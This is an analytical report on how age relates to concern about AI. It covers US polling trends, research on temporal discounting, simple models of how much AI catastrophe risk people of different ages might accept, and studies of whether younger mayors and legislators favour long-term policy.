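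The assumption that ageing explains little of the change in concern is easy to defend for the Pew series on AI in daily life. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose by 24 points between 2021 and 2026. Growing older can't raise that share by itself, because people leave the group when they turn 30. Ageing is also too slow to explain the rise. In 2021 the oldest group was 12 points more concerned than the youngest, so even if ageing caused that whole gap, five decades of it would account for only half of the five-year increase.

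The arrival of a new generation isn't enough either. The group covers twelve years of age, and over five years the people in five of those twelve were replaced by newcomers. If the people who stayed had remained at the 2021 level of 31 percent, the share among newcomers, *x*, would have to satisfy:

(7/12) × 31 + (5/12) × *x* = 55

That gives about 89 percent, which is hard to believe, so many of the people who stayed must have changed their minds. Those who were 18 to 29 in 2021 are now 23 to 34, and concern in the two age groups they now belong to is 55 and 51 percent. Concern among people born in the same years therefore seems to have risen by 20 points or more.

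The jump in concern at every age between 2022 and 2023 looks like a period effect, and ChatGPT's release is an obvious possible cause. Later changes don't fit that pattern, because concern kept rising among adults under 30 while it fell among people aged 50 to 64. Something since 2023 has affected age groups differently, possibly the market for first jobs or arguments over AI in schools and colleges. This will prove to be an age effect if young people's concern fades once they are established in work, or a cohort effect if these early experiences have a lasting influence on their views. Five years of data are too few to tell which it is.

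### How much age matters beside other traits

A regression estimates how much each trait matters when the others are held constant, which is useful here because age groups differ in education, income and party. The results so far suggest that age has a modest effect and that even many traits together predict concern poorly.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups based on their answers to nine questions about AI in an August 2024 Pew survey. The largest group, at 43 percent, was mostly "very concerned" about specific risks. Another 29 percent were "extremely concerned" about nearly everything, and 11 percent had little concern. Rafe and colleagues then estimated how age, gender, education, income, party and other traits affected which group people belonged to.

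People 65 and over were more often in the middle group, which was also the largest, than otherwise similar people aged 30 to 49. Their odds of being extremely concerned rather than in the middle group were 30 percent lower. The whole sample had about 68 extremely concerned people for every 100 in the middle group, and odds 30 percent lower would mean about 48. Older people's odds of being in the least concerned group were also lower, by about half. Adults under 30 didn't differ clearly from those aged 30 to 49. Men had nearly twice the odds of having little concern that women had, so the gender difference was about as large as the largest age difference.

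All the traits together barely predicted which group a person was in. They scored 0.025 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing from the size of the groups and 1 is perfect prediction. The survey also predates most of the rise in concern among young adults, so a newer one might give different estimates for age.

A smaller study reached a similar result a year later. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. The study averaged each person's concern about 16 possible harms and compared these averages by age, gender, education, income, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI, among other traits. Neither age nor self-rated knowledge had a notable effect, and all the traits together explained 8 percent of the differences in concern between people. The averages could hide age gaps if younger people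 worry more about some harms and older people about others. A sample of 403 could also miss a small effect.

*General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion, found that millennials and younger people supported developing AI more than older generations did, even with gender, education, income, party and programming experience held constant. The millennials in that survey are now in their thirties and forties. In the 2024 survey described earlier, support rose slightly with age. The questions differed between the two surveys, but a reversal within a few years is further evidence against a fixed generational attitude.

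None of these three regressions includes how often people use AI. Programming experience and self-rated knowledge are poor substitutes, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may have never programmed and may rate their own knowledge as low. Adding frequency of use to the analysis of Pew's data could well make the age difference larger, as the calculation with Annenberg's figures suggests.

### Following the same people

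Panel data, which record the same people's answers at several times, could show whether changes in use come before changes in opinion. Annenberg already has a small panel of 1,241 people who answered in both spring and summer 2026, and many of them changed how often they used AI. If people who took it up in spring had become less negative by summer, while equally negative people who didn't take it up stayed the same, use would be a plausible cause. If people who were less negative in spring were more likely to start using AI later, opinion would be affecting use. Two surveys four months apart are probably too few to settle this, and an experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a chatbot and some training, then compare the two halves' views of AI a year later.

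For jobs, the panel should record each person's occupation and employer, and include people still looking for work. Researchers could then see whether a graduate becomes more pessimistic after repeated rejections or was just as pessimistic before applying.

Separating age from cohort will take longer. Even a panel has to compare people born at different times, because age and calendar year rise together in any one person's life. If people born around 2002 are still unusually pessimistic in 2036, and those then in their early twenties are not, a cohort effect would be the natural explanation. If those in their early twenties are unusually pessimistic instead, and people born around 2002 no longer are, the pessimism belongs to a stage of life.

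## Whether a shorter remaining life changes how people weigh AI risk

In experiments with money, older people discount the future about as much as younger people do, which counts against the claim that officials near the end of life will ignore AI's later dangers. Surveys of Swiss voters support the claim somewhat better, because voters became less willing to back some long-term policies as they aged. Older people who consider only their own interests have less to lose from an AI catastrophe, and they have a reason to accept more risk to get advanced AI sooner if it would quickly bring medical treatments. That reason mostly disappears if the treatments take decades, and it is much weaker for people who care about their grandchildren.

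### Waiting for money

Psychologists usually measure discounting by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, such as $50 today or $80 in six months. Someone who keeps choosing the earlier sum discounts steeply. *Temporal discounting across adulthood* (Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues, 2022) combined 37 such studies with 104,737 participants. The correlation between age and discounting was −0.068 (95 percent confidence interval −0.170 to 0.035). Taken at face value, this correlation means that older people discount very slightly less, but age would account for less than half a percent of the variation between people. The result did not depend on whether the rewards were real or hypothetical, or whether the delays lasted days or years.

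Two other reviews found averages even closer to zero. *Aging and Economic Preferences* combined 125 results and found a correlation of −0.04, too small to matter by the review's test. *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023) combined 178 results and found a similar average, but concluded that discounting follows a U-shaped curve with age and is lowest around 50. The curve was steeper among people with shorter life expectancies. *Time discounting over the lifespan* (Read and Read, 2004) had already found a U-shaped pattern among 123 people aged 19 to 89, in which the oldest discounted most and the middle-aged least.

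It is unclear whether the U-shape is real. Seaman and colleagues looked for a curve in the 12 data sets that had individual answers and found little sign of one. If it is real, the median member of the House of Representatives, at 57.5, is not far past the most patient age, and only the oldest members would be noticeably impatient. Income may also explain why studies disagree. *Age-related differences in delay discounting* (2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80, and found an age difference among households earning less than $50,000 but not among those earning more than $80,000, as members of Congress do.

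An AI catastrophe would be a loss, and people may treat delayed losses differently from delayed gains. Contrary to what critics of older leaders would expect, *Age, income and the discounting of delayed monetary losses* found that older adults discounted future monetary losses less steeply than younger adults did, especially when the losses were large.

Older people don't discount future money more than younger people do, which is surprising because they are less likely to live to receive it. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 44 percent chance of being alive in ten years. If money is worthless to her after she dies, she should value $100 due in ten years at no more than $44 today, which means discounting by about 8 percent a year even if she is not impatient. Yet when Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*,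 asked 461 American adults aged 18 to 96 about delays of up to ten years, older people discounted less. Perhaps they expected their heirs to receive the money, or perhaps few people think about death when they answer questions about money. Nearly 90 percent of the studies in *Aging and Economic Preferences* used hypothetical payments.

Age may also be the wrong thing to measure, since people's chance of survival may affect how much they discount more than their age does, according to *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*. Studies that offer only money may also miss age differences that appear with other rewards. In *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) offered 120 people aged 22 to 96 rewards related to emotional experience in a laboratory. Older participants discounted how they would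 spend their time more than younger ones did, though age made no difference for money. This fits a theory that people who see little time ahead of them put more value on what they can enjoy now.

No participants in these experiments were asked to weigh a harm that would fall on others after their own death, which is what the charge against older officials is about. Evidence on voting and legacies comes closer.

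### Votes on policies that pay off late

Many public projects cost money now and bring benefits for decades. A voter who counts only her own gains should therefore support them less as she ages. Switzerland is a good place to test this, because its citizens vote on national policies several times a year. *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy* (Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller, 2019) used surveys taken after all 305 federal referendums between 1981 and 2017, and found that younger voters were more likely to support protecting the environment and helping young workers and families.

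To find out whether ageing caused this, the researchers had to separate the effect of age from that of year of birth. In each period, they ranked cohorts, groups of people born at about the same time, from most left-wing to most right-wing, counting environmental protection and support for the young as left-wing. Ranking removes period effects, because a shift that moves everyone equally doesn't change the order. They then followed each cohort's rank over the years. If age alone determined the order, every cohort would move one place to the right each year, as a new youngest cohort joined at the left end. Cohorts moved 0.62 places a year, even after the researchers allowed for differences between them.

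People born from 1955 to 1959 were also further left than people born from 1935 to 1939 had been at the same age, by a margin equal to the effect of 32 years of ageing. But the researchers estimate that five referendums since 2004 would have gone the other way if the population had been as young as it was in 1981.

To test whether older voters had simply grown used to things as they are, the researchers checked whether ageing made people oppose changes to the law in general. It did on some subjects, but it made people more willing to change the law on taxes and public spending, and it had no clear effect on questions such as the size of the army. Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2022) again conclude in the published version of the study that voters of different ages mainly pursue their own expected benefit.

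That benefit may not depend on how long people have left to live. Political views moved fastest around retirement age, but remaining life expectancy shrinks gradually. Retirement changes where people's income comes from and what they want from the state, so it may explain much of the shift.

A 2011 referendum on the Stuttgart 21 railway, one of Germany's largest infrastructure projects, is a more direct test because the project's benefits lay far in the future. Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Steenbeck (2020), in *Direct democracy and intergenerational conflicts in ageing societies*, found that support for the project fell with age. They also reviewed earlier research and found the same pattern in most referendums on projects that cost money early and bring benefits late. Years of building work may also bother older residents more, but the pattern is common enough to give Moyn's charge some support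 as it applies to voters, though not necessarily to politicians.

AI safety rules are a little like such projects because they delay products and reduce profits now to protect people later, though perhaps only a few years later.

### Leaving something behind

Thinking about death may also make people more generous to those who come after them. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni of Duke University and her colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Matter of Time*. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, participants entered a lottery for $1,000 and could promise part of any winnings to a charity for poor communities. Just beforehand, some read about an airline passenger's death in a freak accident and others read a neutral story. Those who had read about the death gave more to a charity that would help people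 in the future than to one that would help people now.

In a second experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy. They decided how much of it the company should use now and how much should go to someone else. Participants who had been reminded of death left more for future users, and the closer they felt to those users, the more they left.

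Legacy motives may be especially strong when people would otherwise pass on a harm. In the six experiments in *Leaving a legacy*, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky found that people felt more guilt and more responsibility towards later generations when dividing burdens than when dividing benefits. The motive can also extend beyond the family. In *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*, Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni found that people who had reflected on their legacy were more willing to leave wealth to causes that benefit society.

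The experiments that used reminders of death deserve limited trust. *Many Labs 4* (2019) failed to replicate a classic experiment of this type in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. NHH's *New publication in Meta-Psychology* describes a Norwegian study that also failed to reproduce such effects, including on new measures. Neither study repeated the lottery or the energy experiment, so those results could still be right. But a 25-year-old who reads about a plane passenger's death still expects to live for decades, so her response is weak evidence of what an 80-year-old does after years of knowing that her time is short.

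For AI, a better test would be to ask people how likely they think they are to be alive in ten or twenty years, then compare people of the same age. A 70-year-old whose parents lived to 98 may expect many more years than one with heart failure, but the polls described earlier put them in the same group. If the one with heart failure worried less about AI's later dangers, a short remaining life would be a likelier cause than age or upbringing.

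### Being alive for a catastrophe, and having years to lose

A simple formula comes close to recent American death rates for men and women together. It starts from a yearly risk of 5 percent at age 80, which halves for every 7.5 years below that age and doubles for every 7.5 years above it, and adds 0.1 percent at every age for accidents and other causes that don't depend much on age:

yearly risk of death at age x = 0.001 + 0.05 × 2^((x − 80) / 7.5)

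The table shows what this implies for four people. "Years lost" is how many more years each person could otherwise have expected to live if they were still alive on that date and a catastrophe then killed everyone.

| Age now | Years left | Alive in 10 years | Years lost | Alive in 25 years | Years lost | Alive in 60 years | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54 | 99% | 45 | 95% | 31 | 40% | 7 |
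| 45 | 36 | 96% | 27 | 80% | 15 | under 1% | – |
| 65 | 19 | 81% | 12 | 29% | 5 | 0% | – |
| 80 | 9 | 44% | 5 | under 1% | – | 0% | – |

These figures assume that death rates stay as they are. Medical progress would raise the figures, mostly for the young, who have longer to benefit from it.

The 80-year-old is a little under half as likely as the 25-year-old to be alive in ten years, but would have far fewer years to lose in a catastrophe then. Multiplying the chance of being alive by the years lost gives an average loss of about 44 years for the younger person and little more than 2 for the older one, a ratio of about twenty to one. The claim that younger people have more at stake is therefore much stronger than the complaint that older officials won't be there to face the results. That complaint is weak for a catastrophe in the 2030s, because the median senator is about 65 and has roughly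 an 80 percent chance of being alive in ten years, probably more since senators are richer than most people.

Selfish 25-year-old legislators would have almost as little reason to prevent a catastrophe sixty years away as selfish 65-year-old ones. Most of today's 25-year-olds would be dead by then, and the rest would lose about seven years of life each. The main victims would be people who are now small children or not yet born.

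Which columns of the table matter depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. The mathematician Olle Häggström fears a catastrophe within the next seven years. Bostrom works through scenarios in which AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the Oxford philosopher recorded in July 2026, covers the case for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over a wide range of dates. Someone who gave equal weight to the three dates in the table would put the chance of being alive for the catastrophe at 78 percent for the 25-year-old and 15 percent for the 80-year-old. Someone sure that it would come within five years, if at all, would put the 80-year-old's chance at 72 percent.

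### Why age can favour speed

The same arithmetic gives older people a reason to want advanced AI soon. Suppose someone expects to live R more years without it, and R + G years if it arrives now and goes well. Suppose also that there is a probability p that it kills everyone at once. Launching it gives her (1 − p) × (R + G) years on average, and never launching it gives her R. If she counts only her own expected years, she should favour launching when

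p < G / (R + G)

If advanced AI would add 20 years to anyone's life, the 80-year-old woman with 9 years left should accept any risk below 69 percent, and the 25-year-old woman with 54 years left should accept any risk below 27 percent. The older woman can accept more risk because she has fewer years to lose and would gain the same 20.

Bostrom calculates that for an average person with 40 years left, a gain of 20 years justifies a risk of up to 33 percent. His main example is far more optimistic and assumes that AI medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, and the acceptable risk would rise to 97 percent. Age hardly matters when the gain is that large, since the limit would be 96 percent at age 25 and 99 percent at age 80, so the conflict between young and old is sharpest when the medical gain is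 modest.

People also have to live long enough to benefit from the treatments. Bostrom points out that new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take more time to spread around the world. He says this about AI systems just short of AGI, but it may also apply for a while after AGI arrives. The next table shows the highest risk of immediate catastrophe worth accepting if the treatments still add 20 years, but only for people who survive until they are ready.

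| Age now | Treatments at once | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| 45 | 36% | 35% | 31% |
| 65 | 51% | 46% | 23% |
| 80 | 69% | 49% | 2% |

If treatments take 25 years to arrive, the 80-year-old has almost nothing to gain, and the 45-year-old has the strongest selfish reason to take the risk. The claim that the oldest people should want the fastest AI holds only if a medical revolution happens within about ten years of launch.

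Assuming that everyone gains the same 20 years may also overstate how much the oldest would gain. If AI instead immediately halved death rates at every age, the 25-year-old would gain about 8 years and the 80-year-old only about 4. Their acceptable risks would be roughly 13 and 32 percent, respectively, so the older woman should still accept more risk.

### Higher incomes do not have the same effect

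Advanced AI might also make people much richer by speeding up economic growth, but it might cause human extinction. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress despite this risk and when it should stop. As Bostrom summarises the model, the risk is constant from year to year, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

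A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times a year's income. Another year of AI progress is worth the risk as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life, measured in years of income

At first this holds, since 0.10 is more than 0.01 × 6. But as people get richer, they value extra income less relative to life. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the value of a year of life reaches ten times income after about 40 years. Society should then stop, after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the last one did, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

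A person with 9 years left and a person with 54 years left should accept the same risk of extinction for the same immediate rise in income, because the income improves every remaining year and extinction takes every remaining year away. If incomes rise gradually, the older person should accept less risk, because she will miss most of the growth. Only the prospect of longer life gives older people a special reason to hurry. In Jones's own model, according to Bostrom's summary, society can tolerate a much higher total risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

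### How long to wait

The break-even formula compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Someone who cares only about her own expected years, and expects a very long life if AI goes well, should wait another year if doing so lowers the risk by more than her chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well.

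If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, a year's delay lowers it by 2 percentage points. The 80-year-old has about a 5 percent chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch would have an 80 percent chance of saving her. Waiting therefore reduces her chance of being saved by 4 points, more than the 2 points she gains from the lower risk, so she should want AI now. For the 25-year-old, the reduction is only about 0.1 points. With death rates from the formula above and Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, she should want to wait about 21 years.

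For the same case, Bostrom's own model recommends a wait of about eight months. He gives everyone the same constant 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, which matches an average of 40 years left. The actual risk is tiny for young adults and high for the very old, so a wait calculated for the average person suits few people. Bostrom acknowledges that old and young people have different interests here, but his paper's tables don't show how much those interests differ.

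People of different ages should agree more about a short pause once AGI exists. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can test the real system. If the 20 percent risk were falling by 90 percent a year, the 80-year-old should want to wait about 11 months and the 25-year-old nearly three years. Medical progress without AGI would also bring their preferences closer. Bostrom notes that if ageing slowed sharply for other reasons, people could wait decades for safer AI and most would still be alive to benefit.

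The option to wait also changes the answer in Jones's model. Houlden (2024) added a possible pause to the model in a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

Impatience can make people want AI later. A person who discounts her future heavily cares less about the extra centuries she might gain from AI, but she still gives almost full weight to the risk of dying at launch. In Bostrom's model, if that risk is 50 percent and never falls, someone who doesn't discount should launch at once, and someone who discounts at 3 percent a year should never launch. The effect reverses if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. So even if older people did discount more, they might not want faster AI.

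### Whether extra years keep their value

Because the break-even formula values every year of life equally, it implies that a person should be indifferent to a coin flip that would either double her remaining life or kill her now. Bostrom thinks few people would accept that gamble, so he also uses a version, based on research in health economics, in which each extra year adds slightly less value than the one before. For the 20-year gain, this version lowers the acceptable risk from 69 to 58 percent for the 80-year-old and from 27 to 21 percent for the 25-year-old, which still leaves a large gap between them.

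A stronger objection is that people need about seventy years for a full life and gain little from more. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", AI should come later, because the 80-year-old has almost nothing to gain from it and the 25-year-old would lose most of what matters in a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that old people value extra years less because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which good AI medicine might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value even years of poor health, which casts doubt on the full-cup view as a description of what they want.

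### Counting other people's years

If the 80-year-old launches AI at a 50 percent risk because that is a good bet for her, she also imposes the risk on the 25-year-old, for whom it is a terrible bet. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only her own life. Binder warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

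Most people aren't that selfish. Suppose the 80-year-old values the years of two 25-year-old grandchildren as much as her own. Together the three have 117 years left and would gain 60, so the highest risk she should accept falls from 69 to 34 percent. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. A 25-year-old who values the years of two 80-year-old grandparents as much as her own should accept a risk of up to 45 percent, compared with 27 percent for herself alone. In this example, counting family means the young person should accept more risk than the old one. In practice, though, young people may give less weight to their grandparents' years than grandparents give to their grandchildren's.

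People who don't exist yet have even more influence on the result. Bostrom leaves them out on purpose, and in earlier work he showed that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose someone values the survival of later generations as much as F years of her own life, and AI would not make those generations better off. The break-even risk becomes

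p < G / (R + G + F)

With G = 20 and F = 100, the limit is 16 percent for the 80-year-old and 11 percent for the 25-year-old. With F = 1,000, it is about 2 percent for both. The more someone cares about what happens after her death, the less her own remaining years affect how much risk she should accept.

In the polls described earlier, older Americans supported safety rules and a pause in some AI research at least as strongly as younger adults did, so their opinions don't seem to come from a selfish preference for speed. Bostrom notes that people's stated views may differ from their narrow interests, because they care about others or have different beliefs about the risk. Many older people may also doubt that AI will cure ageing in time to help them, in which case even a purely selfish 80-year-old would have little reason to want faster AI development.

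## Whether older officeholders neglect long-run risks

Studies in Brazil and Japan found that towns that narrowly elected younger mayors did more for the long term, but details in both studies suggest that the mayors' remaining lifespan was not the main reason. In Italy, the main difference was that younger mayors spent more just before elections. In a test of politicians in three countries, age had no visible effect on their willingness to wait for a larger public benefit. There have been too few recorded votes on advanced AI to show whether age matters there, and the sponsors of strict AI bills include some of the youngest and some of the oldest members of Congress.

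### Four ways age could matter

If officials neglect harms they won't live to see, neglect should differ more between officials aged 50 and 80 than between those aged 40 and 50. The difference should also persist after officials decide to retire, since leaving office doesn't shorten their lives.

The years left in a career could matter separately. A younger politician may still be in office when a distant harm arrives, but she also has far more to lose from defeat at the next election than a colleague who plans to retire. A long career ahead could therefore make her more patient or more short-sighted. If the years left in a career matter, politicians should behave differently when a term limit or planned retirement means they won't run again.

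An age gap caused by differences in familiarity with technology would appear on AI but not on forests or public debt. It is hard to predict whether older or younger lawmakers would be more concerned about AI, because some of the older lawmakers who avoid chatbots also dislike AI. Good staff and briefings should narrow the gap.

Finally, officials may respond to the age of their voters, in which case a 35-year-old who represents a retirement town should act much like a 75-year-old who represents the same town. Politicians' beliefs about voters may also matter. Sheffer and others (2023) expect politicians who think voters care about the long term to favour policies with distant benefits, even when the immediate costs are large.

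Officials can act on their own preferences only when voters can't fully control them. Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner (2022) point out that voters' control is imperfect, so a mostly old political class could consistently favour the old. They add that older politicians may be altruistic towards younger generations, in which case this freedom would not harm the young.

### What a very close election reveals

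In Japan, places that elect young mayors are more populous and have younger residents than places that elect old ones, so they might spend more on children whoever was in charge. To separate the mayor's effect from these differences, researchers compare towns where a younger candidate narrowly beat an older one with towns where the younger candidate narrowly lost. Something as arbitrary as rain on polling day could have changed these results. Across many such elections, the two groups of towns should therefore be similar on average, and a later difference in their policies probably comes from who won.

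In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot an outcome, such as spending per child, against the younger candidate's margin of victory or defeat. They fit one line to towns where the younger candidate lost and another to towns where she won. The gap between the two lines at a margin of zero is the estimated effect of electing the younger candidate.

The method makes the towns similar, but not the candidates. In the Brazilian study described below, 43 percent of the young mayors had been to college, compared with 27 percent of the others. The jump therefore measures the effect of electing a younger person, including her education and anything else that tends to come with youth, rather than the effect of age alone. Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano (2019), in *Old and Young Politicians*, decided against the method because the older winners of close Italian elections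 had more experience in elected office and less education than the younger ones, and were more often men and more often born in the town.

### Young mayors and the Amazon

Protecting a forest costs local farmers and loggers money now, while most of the climate benefit comes later and goes to people elsewhere. *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy* (Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra, 2023) studies mayoral elections in the Brazilian Amazon from 2004 to 2016. Satellites record forest loss there, so mayors can't misreport it. The paper counts candidates as young if they were among the youngest fifth of candidates in the country that year, roughly 35 or younger. Their rivals were almost 18 years older on average.

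Municipalities where the young candidate narrowly won lost 0.56 percentage points less of their forest each year than those where the young candidate narrowly lost. The second group lost an average of 0.76 percent a year, so the reduction was about 74 percent. Local economic output didn't change significantly, although agriculture's share of it fell by about 7 percentage points. Young mayors also gave education a larger share of the budget and took on less long-term debt.

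The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The estimate is based on 169 mayoral terms, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, or from a quarter of the usual loss to more than all of it. When the researchers weighted every election in the comparison equally, instead of weighting the closest ones more heavily, the estimated reduction fell to 50 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Mayors also have limited power over deforestation because federal agencies do most of the enforcement, but they can influence deforestation through farm programmes, roads and leniency towards offenders.

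The reduction was about 0.7 percentage points when the rivals were less than 20 years apart in age and about 0.4 points when they were further apart. If remaining life explained the result, the reduction should have grown with the age gap. Across all close races between candidates of different ages, including those in which neither was young, a victory by the younger candidate made no difference to forest protection on average.

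Dahis and colleagues conclude that young mayors mattered because they belonged to a new generation, which had learned more about climate change at school. In the paper's conclusion, they also credit young mayors' longer time horizon, but this is hard to reconcile with the tests on age gaps. The abstract of a later version gives only the generational explanation. It also reports that young mayors hired more young officials, so part of the effect may have come from their staff.

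The evidence for a cohort effect is also indirect, because being young could produce the same pattern. A mayor elected at 35 in 2004 and one elected at 47 in 2016 were both born around 1969. If schooling explains the result, they should have protected the forest equally well, whereas the first should have done better if youth explains it.

A cohort effect would make it less likely that electing younger people will quickly lead to more careful AI policy. Today's 35-year-old politicians left school long before ChatGPT, so they were taught no more about advanced AI than their 70-year-old colleagues were.

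### Daycare centres in Japan

Japan's falling birth rate threatens its pensions and health care decades from now, and daycare is one of the few remedies that a mayor controls. For *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter*, McClean (2023) collected data on 12,191 candidates in 6,371 mayoral elections between 2006 and 2019. He compared towns where a candidate under 50 narrowly beat someone 50 or older with towns where the younger candidate narrowly lost. The two candidates were 19 years apart on average.

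Electing the younger candidate raised the child welfare spending that mayors can control by about 36 percent, or $192 per child. The confidence interval is wide, from 6 to 74 percent. Spending on the elderly didn't fall. Younger mayors also shifted money from the present to the future, cutting short-term subsidies for families by about 23 percent and roughly doubling long-term investment, mostly in buildings such as daycare centres. The doubling is approximate because McClean treats differences in logarithms as percentages. This works well for small changes, but a difference of 1.0 strictly means spending 2.7 times as much. Investment also jumps whenever a small town builds a single nursery.

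McClean attributes part of the effect to longer time horizons, and his interviews with 15 mayors support this explanation. Younger mayors talked about policies that would last for the next 20 to 30 years, while older ones talked about residents' immediate needs and what they could achieve in one term. But personal experience also seems to matter a lot. Mayors under 50 who had children raised child welfare spending by 55 percent, compared with 22 percent for those without children. One younger mayor had struggled to find a daycare place, while an older mayor couldn't understand why young parents complained, since benefits had been much less generous in the past.

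The age of the voters doesn't explain the result. Younger mayors raised spending by 56 percent where the median voter was 50 or older and by 21 percent where the median voter was younger. That difference could be chance, but if young mayors were courting young voters, the increase should have been larger where voters were younger.

Two other findings weaken the Japanese result as evidence of foresight. Younger mayors paid for some of the building by issuing bonds, which passes part of the cost to later taxpayers. When McClean used all the elections instead of only the close ones, mayors under 50 raised child welfare spending by just 7 percent. Other differences between towns are more likely to bias that estimate, but it may be closer to what a typical young mayor does.

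### Election dates in Italy

Alesina and colleagues studied about 23,000 mayoral terms in Italy between 1998 and 2014. They compared the same town under mayors of different ages, then repeated the analysis for elections won by five percentage points or less. Over a whole term, younger and older mayors collected and spent about the same amounts. House prices, which should rise if a town is better run, didn't depend on the mayor's age either.

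The timing of capital spending, on things like roads and schools, did depend on the mayor's age. In the year before an election, younger mayors who could run again raised it by about 7 to 10 euros per resident, roughly a tenth of the yearly average of 78 euros. Older mayors hardly raised it.

VoxEU's *Does a politician's age matter for policy?* argues that ambition explains this extra spending better than concern for the future does. Roads last for decades, but patient mayors would invest more in every year of the term. Younger mayors had more to gain from winning. They were also more likely to win, as ten extra years of age lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 35 percent.

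If young legislators behave the same way, they may support AI safety rules early in a term and avoid them when an election is near, particularly if the rules would cost local jobs. They would also have more to fear from the AI industry's campaign money than a colleague who is about to retire.

### Older members of Congress

In Congress, a member's age seems to matter mainly on subjects that get little public attention. Curry and Haydon (2015), in *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress*, studied which members introduced bills on subjects especially important to older Americans. According to LegBranch's *Congress is old. Does it matter?*, they found 463 such bills among more than 13,000 introduced between 2005 and 2008. They related these bills to each member's age and to the likely influence of older people in the member's district.

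According to McClean's summary of the published study, members aged 65 and over were slightly more likely than others to introduce bills on the less prominent of these subjects. On prominent subjects, the likelihood varied with the number of older people in the district, not with the member's own age. This fits the idea that politicians follow their own interests when voters aren't paying attention.

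Few people base their vote on the risk of AI catastrophe, so by this logic an official's own age could influence how they handle it. Age would have less influence if AI became a leading election issue. But Curry and Haydon measured attention to older people's problems, which isn't the same as neglect of the future. A senator can work on both Medicare and AI. Introducing a bill also takes little effort, and most bills never become law. Haydon concluded that a Congress closer to the public's age would be different, but he didn't claim it would be better.

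### How patient politicians are

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decisions as ordinary citizens. In one decision, the government could build a community centre within six months with a guaranteed $10 million, or wait two years for a larger budget. The researchers raised the later budget in steps from $11 million to $25 million and recorded the amount at which each person first chose to wait.

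*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports that politicians switched at $14.3 million on average and citizens at $14.6 million. Since the larger budget comes a year and a half after the smaller one, these amounts imply discounting of about 27 percent a year for politicians and 29 percent for citizens. The difference could easily be due to chance. On average the two groups were almost equally impatient, although Sheffer and colleagues call politicians' time preferences "distinct" in the paper's abstract.

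The analysis of 208 politicians rules out a large effect of age but not a moderate one. The estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of about $40,000 for each year of age. Two politicians thirty years apart in age could therefore still differ by up to $1.2 million, which would mean, for example, that one discounts at 23 percent a year and the other at 30 percent.

Among citizens, older people were slightly more patient, by about $0.2 million for every ten years of age, if the variable that the researchers label as age is actually year of birth. It appears to be, since their equations would otherwise predict negative budgets. This result agrees with the experiments on money in the general public, which also don't show older people to be more impatient.

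The same project bears on Moyn's claim that old leaders let problems get worse. In another task, politicians and citizens chose between two economic plans, one described as the existing policy. Sixty-seven percent of politicians and 64 percent of citizens chose the existing policy, and a politician's age didn't clearly predict the choice. Politicians were also more willing than citizens to put new money into a loan programme that had fallen short of its target (84 percent compared with 71 percent). Age again had no clear effect.

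These tests can't rule out that older officials neglect harms that would come after their deaths, because nearly all the politicians could expect to be alive when the community centre opened in two years. The tests do count against the broader idea that old politicians are generally impatient or rigid.

### From town halls to national AI law

Mayors can often act alone, which legislators can almost never do. This is partly why McClean chose to study Japanese mayors, who draft the budget themselves and nearly all run as independents. Members of Congress have to deal with party leaders, committee chairs and the president, so personal differences have less influence on what they do.

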